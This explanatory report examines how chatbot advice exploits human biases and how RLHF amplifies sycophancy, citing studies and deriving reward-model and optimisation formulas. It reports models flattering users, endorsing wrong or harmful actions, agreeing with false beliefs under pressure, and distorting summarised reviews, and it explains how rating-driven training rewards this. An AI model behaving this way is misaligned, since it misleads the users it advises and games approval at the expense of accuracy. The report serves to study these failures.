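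The order also affected the model, even though Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the model's own list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when it had been shown them and 3 per cent when it had not. A doctor who answers first may avoid anchoring on the model, but sharing that answer may make the second opinion less independent. Keeping the answer out of the prompt would avoid this problem.

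Advice can also influence people on questions with no agreed answer. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), participants received advice on whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. The advice swayed their judgements whether or not it came with an argument. They may have anchored on the advice or decided to defer to the adviser, and the result is consistent with both.

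Other evidence suggests that a chatbot's advice does not always sway people. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a donation with a language model or another person, or received no advice. They judged the language models more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but their final donation decisions did not differ between the three groups. People may be harder to sway when a decision concerns their own money and values than when they are estimating an unfamiliar quantity.

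### Framing in chatbot summaries

A first impression can come from wording as well as from a number. In a framing effect, people choose differently when someone describes the same options in different words. Chatbots have many opportunities to produce this effect because people use them to summarise texts they don't intend to read.

Alessa, Somane and colleagues studied this at the University of California San Diego in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025). Seventy people read either original product reviews or summaries by language models, then said whether they would buy the products, which included headsets, headlamps and radios. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, they said yes in 84 per cent of cases after reading a summary and in 52 per cent after reading an original review. The paper's abstract gives this as "32%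 more likely" to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62 per cent. The price people were willing to pay rose by 4.5 per cent.

The researchers had chosen summaries with extreme changes, in which the model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. Such changes were rare. In an earlier version of the paper, Alessa and colleagues reported that only about 4 per cent of four models' summaries of Amazon reviews turned positive in this way. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which occurred in 6 to 7 per cent of summaries by three of the models and 21 per cent by the fourth. These summaries therefore weakened praise more often than they added it. The experiment shows how much a badly distorted summary can matter, but it doesn't show that chatbot summaries generally make people buy more.

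The study also does not isolate the effect of framing. A summary that makes a negative review positive has probably left out complaints, so its readers had different facts as well as different wording. The study compared the summaries with full reviews, rather than with accurate summaries of the same length, and the purchases were hypothetical. One of the paper's peer reviewers asked for a comparison with human summarisers, and Alessa and colleagues agreed that their study could not show whether people would do better or worse.

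The published paper reports that the models changed the sentiment of a text in 26 per cent of cases when summarising it, averaged over news interviews and product reviews. This figure depends on another model, GPT-4o-mini, which labelled each text as positive, neutral or negative. Its labels matched customers' star ratings 92 per cent of the time in a check on 500 Amazon reviews. If its errors on a review and on the summary were independent, they would produce false changes in about 15 per cent of cases, close to the rate measured for three of the four original models on Amazon reviews. The errors are probably related, so the share of false changes should be smaller.

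In one published example, a customer praised a tablet, listed its faults and ended by saying that they were returning it. The classifier called the review neutral and the summary negative, but it is hard to say that the summary distorted anything, since it kept some of the praise and correctly reported the return.

Alessa and colleagues tried 18 ways of making the models' output more faithful, and none worked consistently. With one model, making negative words less likely reduced the share of summaries that changed the review's sentiment from 14.5 to 13.6 per cent, but the share that emphasised the opening at the expense of the middle rose from 7 to 18 per cent.

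In the experiments reported in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), people who used a model with a partisan bias were more likely to adopt opinions and make decisions that matched that bias, even when they supported the other party. Those who knew more about AI were slightly less affected. Here too, the slanted answers may have given people new arguments as well as a new frame, so framing alone may not explain the effect.

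### Committing to an answer first

If people anchor on an early answer, an obvious remedy is to ask for their own answer before showing them the chatbot's, which is a type of cognitive forcing function. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people and a simulated AI system. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. The system identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time.

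Some participants decided before seeing the advice and could then revise their choice. Others had to click a button to see the advice, and others had to wait 30 seconds for it. The researchers compared these three designs with two that showed the advice and an explanation immediately.

| | Immediate advice | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
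| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance but did not improve overall accuracy. Since the system was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that people with forcing designs did about 5 points worse when it was right. They caught more bad advice but seem to have rejected some good advice too. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so committing to an answer first was not significantly better than waiting 30 seconds. The benefit may have come from extra time to think rather than from the absence of an anchor.

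People also found these forcing designs more complex. When the system was wrong, they performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The forcing designs mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, though this group liked them less than immediate advice. Others benefited less but did not rate the forcing designs lower.

Later tests have given mixed results. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) describes an experiment in which 34 employees of a multinational company answered questions about staff policies and benefits, with suggested replies from a language model. Half of the suggestions had no basis in the company's documents. These bad suggestions lowered the quality of the final replies, and writing a reply before seeing the suggestion did not reduce this effect. But participants used only 13 per cent of the bad suggestions,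 compared with 92 per cent of the good ones, so there was little overreliance to prevent. With only 34 participants, the experiment could also easily have missed a modest benefit.

One participant in that study first wrote that they did not have the information a customer wanted, but replaced this with a version of the model's unfounded answer after seeing it. Another complained that it was "easier to edit someone's work than to start from scratch". People in this group had to write their own answer first on only some tasks. On the others, they used the AI's text 61 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent in a group whose tool highlighted relevant passages. The researchers suggest that people were making up for the extra effort of writing first, but the difference was not statistically significant.

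Forcing can fail in larger samples too. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. The failure was clearest among people who get less enjoyment from effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026), a review of the roles people give language models in decisions, also cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse.

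What people are asked to think about before reviewing an AI's draft seems to matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people did writing tasks in which an AI tool produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, and others had to consider what would happen if a key step changed. Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance most and did not increase mental effort, but users found the questions about changed steps more helpful. Answering both kinds appeared to be no better and possibly worse. Participants did not commit to an answer of their own, so the experiment is better evidence for a short, well-chosen interruption than for committing first.

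### How ratings might treat an anchoring answer

These experiments recorded people's opinions and decisions but did not train a model on them, so we can only infer whether user feedback rewards anchoring. We might expect it to, partly because an anchor can change the standard by which people judge the answer. After reading £80, the bicycle's owner may find that price less outlandish than they would have beforehand, and be less inclined to give a thumbs-down. If the bicycle then fails to sell, the owner will already have rated the answer. They might later stop using the chatbot, but only if they blame its suggestion.

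Satisfaction may also be a poor guide to how advice affected people. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, 96 per cent of doctors in one group and 98 per cent in the other enjoyed working with the model, so ratings would hardly have distinguished between the two orders. In the donation experiment, people found the language models more convincing, but the advice had no measurable effect on their decisions. A company that rewards convincing answers could therefore favour a persuasive style whether or not it anchors anyone.

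The remedy of asking for the user's own estimate first seems more likely to lose approval than the anchoring answer, at least in explicit ratings. The question takes effort to answer, and the findings of Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the people it helps most may like it least. Implicit feedback could favour the question because it lengthens the conversation, which a company might count as engagement, but neither kind of feedback records whether the bicycle sold.

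## Preferring a chatbot that agrees and seems to care

People often like a chatbot better when it shifts towards their opinion. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the facts or good advice warrant. It appeals to people's preference for information that supports their beliefs, and to their habit of treating a talking computer as a person.

### Confirmation bias

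Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret and remember information in ways that support what one already believes. The psychologist Peter Wason demonstrated part of it in 1960. He told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers. He told them whether each set fit. The rule was that the numbers must increase. Many people guessed a narrower rule, such as even numbers going up by two, and proposed sets that fit their guess, such as 8, 10, 12. They grew more confident with each "yes", although they could not tell from these sets which rule was right, because the sets fit both.

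Chatbots make this mistake easy to repeat. Du (2025), in *Confirmation Bias in Generative AI Chatbots*, points out that someone who asks why a theory is definitely true has already assumed that it is. A model that continues the conversation in the most plausible way may give reasons for the theory without questioning it, and its later answers build on the earlier ones. It may also mislead by leaving out counterarguments. Du offers no data on how often this happens.

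Trusting someone who agrees with you is not always a mistake. If you are usually right, accurate advisers will agree with you more often than inaccurate ones. The mistake is to give the same weight to agreement from an adviser who would have agreed anyway. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that she was in the right in a quarrel. She asks a friend who judges such things correctly 80 per cent of the time, whoever is asking, and the friend takes her side. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she was in the right is now

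(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 0.86

A chatbot that always sides with the user will agree whether she is right or wrong, so the 0.8 and 0.2 chances of agreement both become 1. The probability that she is right stays at 0.6, but if she takes the chatbot for an independent judge, she will feel as sure as if her friend had agreed.

People also enjoy validation for its own sake. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that people value seeing themselves as generous and moral, and judge an algorithm fairer when its decision favours them.

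### Social responses to computers

In 1966, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that could imitate a psychotherapist. It picked out keywords from what a person typed and turned the person's words into questions. ELIZA understood nothing, but people confided in it. Weizenbaum later wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after she exchanged a few messages with it.

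In *Computers are social actors* (1994), Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University argued that people apply social rules to computers even though they know computers have no feelings. In one of their experiments, people rated a computer more favourably when that same computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, as if they were being polite. A chatbot's rating buttons appear in the conversation, so politeness may raise its ratings too.

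Nass also studied flattery with B. J. Fogg in *Silicon Sycophants* (1997). Participants played a guessing game with a computer that praised their contributions. The researchers told some participants that the praise reflected their performance and others that it was unrelated. Both groups enjoyed the game more and thought better of the computer than people who received no praise, even though the second group had no reason to believe the praise.

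Gulati and Oliver connect this research to chatbots through the halo effect, in which one good quality, such as politeness, leads people to assume others, such as accuracy. They also suggest that people confide in a text-only chatbot partly because it has no face to show disapproval.

### How often chatbots side with the user

Cheng and colleagues measured social sycophancy, their term for affirming users' actions, views and self-image rather than a factual claim. A model can be sycophantic in this sense even while contradicting the user. If someone writes that they think they did something wrong, for example, the model might reply that they did what was right for them.

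The researchers tested 11 models in 2025, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, on three collections of text. The first contained 3,027 requests for personal advice. The second contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The third contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

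For the advice and the harmful actions, another language model labelled each reply according to whether it approved of what the user had done or planned to do. The main measure was the action endorsement rate:

Action endorsement rate = approving replies / (approving replies + disapproving replies)

| | People | Models (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice | 39% | 87% |
| Reddit posts judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
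| Harmful actions | – | 47% |

The paper's best-known result is that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", a figure in percentage points. On requests for advice, the models' rate was 87 per cent and people's was 39 per cent, a difference of about 48 points but a relative increase of over 120 per cent. On the Reddit posts, the difference was 51 points, and a relative increase can't be calculated because people's rate was zero. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), the 49% figure covers these two collections, and it roughly matches the average of the two differences. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported it as "49 percent more likely", which understates the difference. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* correctly gives the gaps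 for individual models as 38 to 55 percentage points.

The endorsement rate leaves out replies that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved. For the advice requests, these made up 57 to 86 per cent of each model's replies and 68 per cent of people's, according to the preprint released under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). When they are included, 12 per cent of people's replies openly approved and 19 per cent openly disapproved, while 11 to 40 per cent of the models' replies approved and only 2 to 7 per cent disapproved. Two small models approved about as often as people did, so the most consistent difference is that the models rarely disapproved.

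The zero for the Reddit posts reflects how the researchers selected them. They chose posts on which the forum's verdict, taken from the most popular comment, went against the author. Other people reading the same posts would sometimes side with the author, so part of the models' 51 per cent may reflect ordinary disagreement. A model that judged conflicts badly in both directions would also score well above zero, and ruling this out would require knowing how often the models condemned people whom the forum had cleared. The models also differed widely, with The Decoder reporting rates from 18 per cent for Gemini to 79 per cent for Qwen.

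Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the forum may have its own norms, but report that their findings held when they used the judgements of online crowd workers instead. The models also had to answer these posts with only a verdict. When the researchers let them reply at length, the average rate rose to 56 per cent.

In July 2026, *Science* published a broader objection in a letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. According to the extracts in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Meng argues that popular comments and expert advice may not show how people respond to each other in real life, where they flatter each other too. A friend who hears about a quarrel in person is probably gentler than a stranger on Reddit. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues say the right comparison depends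 on the role people expect AI to play. They chose strangers with no stake in the conflict because users often see AI as a neutral outsider. They leave open whether friends would differ from the models more or less than strangers did.

Their choice is reasonable for someone who asks who was right, but less suitable for someone who wants comfort. People often want both from the same conversation.

### Feeling in the right after a quarrel

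Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to test how agreement affects the person receiving it. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum. In one, a man tells his family at Christmas that his wife is six weeks pregnant, although his brother's wife miscarried three weeks earlier. Participants then read a reply saying either that they were in the wrong or that they were not.

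In the third experiment, people recalled a real conflict of their own, such as leaving a sibling off the guest list for a party, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, and to be polite and empathetic in both cases.

Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how the average ratings after agreement differed from those after disagreement.

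| | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated source varied (801) | Real conflict (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 (62%) | +1.53 (43%) | +1.04 (25%) |
| Willingness to repair | −1.45 (28%) | −1.03 (21%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, probably because they already knew the other person and had had time to form a view before the eight-message chat.

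None of the experiments had a neutral chatbot, so it is unclear whether the agreeing replies made people too sure of themselves, the disagreeing ones made them doubt themselves, or both. Cheng and colleagues say they had trouble creating a neutral condition because people often read neutral replies as approval. The disagreeing chatbot condemned everyone, whatever they had done, even though the researchers had asked for conflicts in which either side might have a point, so it was not a model of good advice.

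But the experiment with real conflicts shows that a chatbot can distort people's judgement. The researchers assigned people to the two chatbots at random, so the two groups should have behaved equally well on average. If one group felt more in the right, the judgements of at least one group must have been inaccurate.

The agreeing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this led people to focus on their own side of the story. Someone who wonders how the sister-in-law felt at Christmas may decide to apologize even if no one recommends it.

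The main results concern what people said they would do. The closest measure of behaviour is a message participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. Half of those who had received agreement apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had received disagreement. Participants did not have to send the message, and the researchers did not check whether anyone made peace.

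### Tone and labels

Making the chatbot sound less like a friend did not help. The researchers wrote two versions of each reply with the same content, one warm and informal, the other neutral and machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on how far people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers, told reporters the same thing, according to Fortune (2026).

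The other remedy is to tell people they are reading an AI's words. In the second experiment, participants read identical replies, but the researchers told some that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those told it was a person trusted the writer more and thought the reply was better. But the stated source made no significant difference to their judgements of the conflict. As in the donation experiment, how much people trusted the source did not match how much it influenced them.

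Agreement had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective. This may mean that a reputation for neutrality makes flattery more persuasive. But the researchers measured these opinions after people had read the reply, so people may have called the adviser objective because its reply had convinced them.

Stanford's summary also says that participants described both kinds of chatbot as objective equally often, and concludes that they could not tell when a chatbot was being too agreeable. The evidence for that conclusion is thin, because most participants didn't raise the subject. In the preprint, 7 per cent of people who talked to the agreeing chatbot mentioned objectivity or lack of bias in their written comments, compared with 8 per cent of the others.

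Flattery can be hard to spot in a single reply. In an example from Stanford, someone had pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model never said that the person was right, but it called the behavior "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship. Cheng's team has since found that a model becomes more critical if it has to begin its answer with "wait a minute".

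### Liking flattery or disliking criticism

In all three experiments, people preferred the chatbot that agreed with them. They rated its replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, and in the two experiments for which the paper gives percentages, they were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use it again. They also said they trusted its competence and morals more. Companies collect these kinds of reactions, although here too the researchers recorded only whether people intended to return, not whether they did.

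Without a neutral chatbot for comparison, these ratings do not show whether people liked the flattery or disliked the criticism. If people merely dislike criticism, ratings will push a model to stop criticising them but not to flatter them more, whereas if they like flattery, a model could keep getting higher ratings by increasing it.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, included the missing comparison. They used the model GPT-5.4-mini in four versions:

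- The "objective" version had instructions to judge claims on their merits and to hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good argument.
- The mildly sycophantic version acknowledged the user's view first and raised any concerns gently.
- The strongly sycophantic version put agreement ahead of accuracy.
- The default version had no special instructions about its manner.

On a published test, the default version agreed with users' stated views 72 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the objective version and 90 per cent for the strongly sycophantic one. In another test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions. After these challenges, the objective version was correct 82 per cent of the time, the default version 60 per cent and the strongly sycophantic version 9 per cent.

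Naveed and Fain then assigned 200 people to one version each to discuss three policy questions, including whether a four-day working week should become standard. Another 198 people wrote two emails and revised them using feedback from one of the versions. Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than each of the others, and less trustworthy than the default. The sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the default.

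This suggests that people rate a chatbot lower for challenging them and, less clearly, higher for extra flattery. A company that followed such ratings would have little reason to make its default model more sycophantic, but some reason not to make it less so. Each version had only about 50 participants per study, however, so the studies could have missed a modest preference for flattery.

The study also does not show that people dislike accuracy. The factual questions came from a separate test that participants never saw, and the policy questions had no correct answers. People gave lower ratings to the manner of a chatbot that questioned their views or drafts. They might feel differently if it caught an error that would have cost them money. In the email task, the extra criticism did not significantly improve the final emails, so participants had little reason to value it.

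A chatbot may be able to win approval without taking the user's side. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people talked to a chatbot that supported their view, opposed it or took a balanced position. Average trust was 5.49 for the balanced chatbot and 5.17 for the supportive one, both statistically significantly higher than the 4.56 for the opposing one. Some participants praised the opposing chatbot's reasoning, so people can see merit in an argument and still trust its source less. A couple also complained that it sometimes changed its opinion, which would be a good reason to trust it less.

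### More extreme and more certain

A chatbot's agreement can affect political opinions as well as private quarrels. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* describes three experiments by Rathje and colleagues (2025) on topics such as gun control and abortion. Participants stated their position and how certain they were of it, then talked to a chatbot that validated their beliefs, one that challenged them, or one with no special instructions. The experiments had 1,083, 1,019 and 1,183 participants.

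Conversations with the validating chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. People also rated themselves further above average on desirable traits, even though the conversations were about politics. Hahn and Harris's objection to such questionnaires is weaker here because the study compared randomly assigned groups that answered the same questions.

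In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated the effects of validation and information. Some of the agreeing chatbots presented facts about the topic, while others only expressed agreement, and the researchers divided the disagreeing chatbots in the same way. One-sided facts did the most to make people more extreme and certain, while validation did the most to make the conversation enjoyable. This suggests that asking a chatbot to drop the compliments would make it less pleasant to use but leave much of its influence on opinions intact. People also tended to see the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as biased, as confirmation bias would predict.

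Naveed and Fain, by contrast, found no significant difference between their four versions in how often people changed their opinions. Their study was much smaller, and counting changed opinions can miss people who keep the same opinion but hold it more strongly. They also found that people who talked to the objective version were more likely to lose confidence in their view than people who talked to the default one. On open policy questions, somewhat less confidence may well be an improvement.

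### Training a model to sound warm

Cheng and colleagues kept the content of each reply the same when they varied its tone. Training a model to be warmer, however, may change what it says as well as how it says it.

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic…* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five language models to give warmer answers and compared each one with its original version. The warmer models made more mistakes on factual and medical questions. They were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad.

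One possible explanation is that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other, so a model trained on warm examples learns to do both. Whatever the cause, training models to sound friendly led them to give more bad advice, even though a friendly tone did not make bad advice more influential in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues. A company that rewards its model for replies users find kind could therefore make it less accurate without seeing this in the ratings, since users often can't tell when an answer is wrong.

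### Attachment over four weeks

A single conversation can't show whether people become attached to a chatbot. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI ran a longer randomised trial, and Fang and colleagues published its main results in 2025. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Some received a personal topic each day, some a non-personal one, and others could talk about anything. The researchers also varied whether people typed or used a voice version.

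People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and to spend less time with other people. The researchers set only a daily minimum for how long people talked, so lonely people may have chosen to talk more, and this result does not show that the chatbot made anyone lonely. The randomised part of the trial is better evidence of cause and effect, but it compared different ways of using ChatGPT and had no group that went without it.

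*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) uses the same trial to study whom people would turn to. At the start, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues and, separately, whether they would choose a human, so they could want both. The paper concludes that AI emotional support is better only when people choose it, but that it shifts their preferences even when they haven't chosen it. Someone might therefore come to rely on a chatbot for comfort after using it for some other reason.

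In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) found across five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants that sycophantic AI made dealing with other people feel like more work and less rewarding. People who are used to a chatbot that never objects may find it tiring to talk to a friend who sometimes does.

This would mislead a company that judges its chatbot by return visits, since people would come back more often partly because the alternatives had become less attractive. Some companion apps go further and discourage people from ending a conversation, but an agreeable chatbot could have a similar effect without being designed to.

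### Comfort without endorsement

Support from a chatbot can also do good, which has to be weighed against these risks. Meng warns that reducing sycophancy could also reduce the empathy that people value in chatbots, and considers balancing support and disagreement an unsolved problem, particularly for vulnerable people. Cheng and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they talked to AI instead of people for serious conversations, and nearly half of American adults under 30 said they had asked AI for relationship advice. Some of them may have had nobody else to ask. None of the experiments compared a sycophantic chatbot with having no one to talk to, so they can't show whether people with nobody else would be better off without the chatbot.

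A reply can comfort someone without approving of what they did, however. In the story about the pregnancy, one version of the disagreeing reply began by speaking as a friend, said that the timing had been hard on the sister-in-law, and accepted that the man had probably not meant to upset anyone. In the preprint, people rated this kind of warm criticism somewhat higher for integrity and goodwill than the same criticism in a neutral tone, but the effect was not significant after the published paper's correction for multiple comparisons. Warmth did not produce a comparable increase for replies that agreed.

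## How biased ratings turn into model behaviour

People's preference for agreement can change a chatbot only if it appears in the preference data, passes into the reward model and alters what the chatbot writes. Researchers have looked for this preference in real datasets and reward models, and fairly simple mathematics shows when training will strengthen it.

### Agreement in preference data

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provides some of the earliest evidence. The researchers used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of crowd workers' choices between responses. They then estimated how much each feature changed the chance that people preferred a response. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always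 the most predictive. People were also more likely to prefer truthful responses, and no feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

Users are often right, so a preference for responses that agree with them is not necessarily a bias. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate deserved agreement from undeserved. An AI grader judged whether each user's claim was valid and placed each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The researchers used it to grade human choices from HH-RLHF, from Chatbot Arena, where users of a public website vote between two models' answers, and from Community Alignment, where annotators from five countries choose among four answers.

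| | Preferred response agreed more | Equally | Less | More, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

In all three datasets, people favoured agreement when the user had made a valid factual claim, as they should. When users were wrong about a moral or personal matter, the results differed. In Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable response won more often than it lost, by 23.4 percentage points. In HH-RLHF the margin was 3.4 points, and in Community Alignment the more agreeable response lost slightly more often than it won. Preference data can therefore reward flattery, depending on who rates the answers, which questions the raters see and what instructions they have.

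Raters may also approve a wrong answer because they can't tell that it is wrong. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and asked crowd workers to choose between a response that explained the error and one that argued convincingly for it. The workers, who had no internet access, usually chose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They were judging answers to someone else's message, so a wish for personal validation probably doesn't explain their mistakes. The test was also severe, because the researchers had picked each misleading response as the best of 4,096 attempts.

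### Length, hedging and agreement in reward models

A reward model trained on people's choices can learn to reward any feature that tends to accompany approval. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) examines five stylistic biases, including higher scores for long responses and for exclamation marks.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models, including the one that then led a standard ranking. To test for length bias, they used school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer and a padded version of the correct answer. The padded versions averaged 477 words and the others fewer than 190. The oldest reward model could barely distinguish correct answers from wrong ones at ordinary length, but it usually scored the padded correct answers above the wrong ones, apparently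 because they were longer. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

Fein and colleagues found that all five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began "I'm not entirely sure". Hedging a correct answer reduced the models' accuracy in picking it by an average of 22.6 per cent. Steyvers and colleagues found that people have more confidence in answers that sound sure. Ratings that reflect this tendency could produce the pattern in the models, although Fein and colleagues did not trace its source.

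To test agreement, the researchers took questions on which a reward model scored the right answer highest, and added a message in which the user suggested a wrong one. The wrong answer then scored highest in 24 per cent of cases with the best model and 63 per cent with the oldest. Fein and colleagues reduced the length and hedging biases by removing a single direction from the models' internal activity. This did not work for agreement, because it also lowered the scores of responses that agreed with users who were right.

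AI raters do not necessarily avoid the problem. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to the preferences of Google's Gemma, which had judged responses by Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but sycophantic responses still received higher scores.

### From choices to rewards

Reward models usually turn choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry rule, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

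P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

Here x is the user's prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two responses, r(x, y) is the reward for response y to that prompt, and e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. Equal rewards give each response a 50 per cent chance. Solving for the difference gives

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = ln(P / (1 − P))

where P is the chance that y₁ wins. Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and adds that they think it does. It doesn't. If raters choose an answer that agrees over one that corrects the user 60 per cent of the time, the agreeing answer's reward is higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405. Only differences matter, so we can set the correcting answer's reward to 0.

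A rate of 60 per cent is close to the 59 per cent in the table for HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, although those figures also include agreement with users who were right.

### From rewards to behaviour

In RLHF, developers train the chatbot to earn a high reward without drifting too far from the model they started with. For each prompt, the training goal is to maximise

average reward − (1/β) × KL

The KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities for its responses have moved from the starting model's. The number β sets the optimisation pressure. A large β makes drifting cheap, so training pushes harder towards high rewards. (Many papers use β for the inverse of this quantity.) The exact solution is

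π_β(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y)) / Z

π_base(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives response y, and π_β(y | x) is the probability after training. Each response's old probability is multiplied by a weight, e^(βr), that grows with its reward. Dividing by Z, the average weight under the starting model, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this solution to work out when a behaviour becomes more common. Let g be 1 for responses that show the behaviour and 0 for the rest. After training, the average of g is the starting model's average of g × e^(βr), divided by Z. Subtracting the old average gives

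change in g = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance, Cov, is the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages. It is positive when the two tend to be high together. Z is always positive, so a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it has a positive covariance with the exponential reward weight among the starting model's responses.

For a behaviour that a response either shows or doesn't, the formula becomes

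change in g = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the starting model's rate of the behaviour, m₁ is the average weight of responses that show it, and m₀ is the average weight of those that don't.

In the muscle example, suppose the starting model agrees with the user 30 per cent of the time. For simplicity, every agreeing answer has a reward of 0.405 and every correcting answer a reward of 0. With β = 1, the weights are 1.5 and 1, so Z is 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.15. Training raises the agreement rate by 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 / 1.15, or about 0.09, to 39 per cent. With β = 5, an agreeing answer's weight is 1.5⁵, about 7.6, and the rate rises to about 76 per cent.

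| β | Weight of an agreeing answer | Agreement, starting from 30% | Agreement, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 39% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 2.25 | 49% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 76% | 7% |
| 10 | 57.7 | 96% | 37% |

The raters in this example were nearly evenly split, but strong optimisation produces a model that almost always agrees with the mistake. A model that rarely agrees at first needs much stronger optimisation to reach the same rate, and one that never agrees would stay at zero, because zero multiplied by any weight is still zero.

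### Choosing the best of several answers

A company can also use a reward model without further training. In best-of-N selection, the chatbot writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for this method:

change in g = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

U is a response's reward rank, the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than it does. Raising U to a high power leaves significant weight only on the highest-scoring responses, so increasing N has much the same effect as increasing β.

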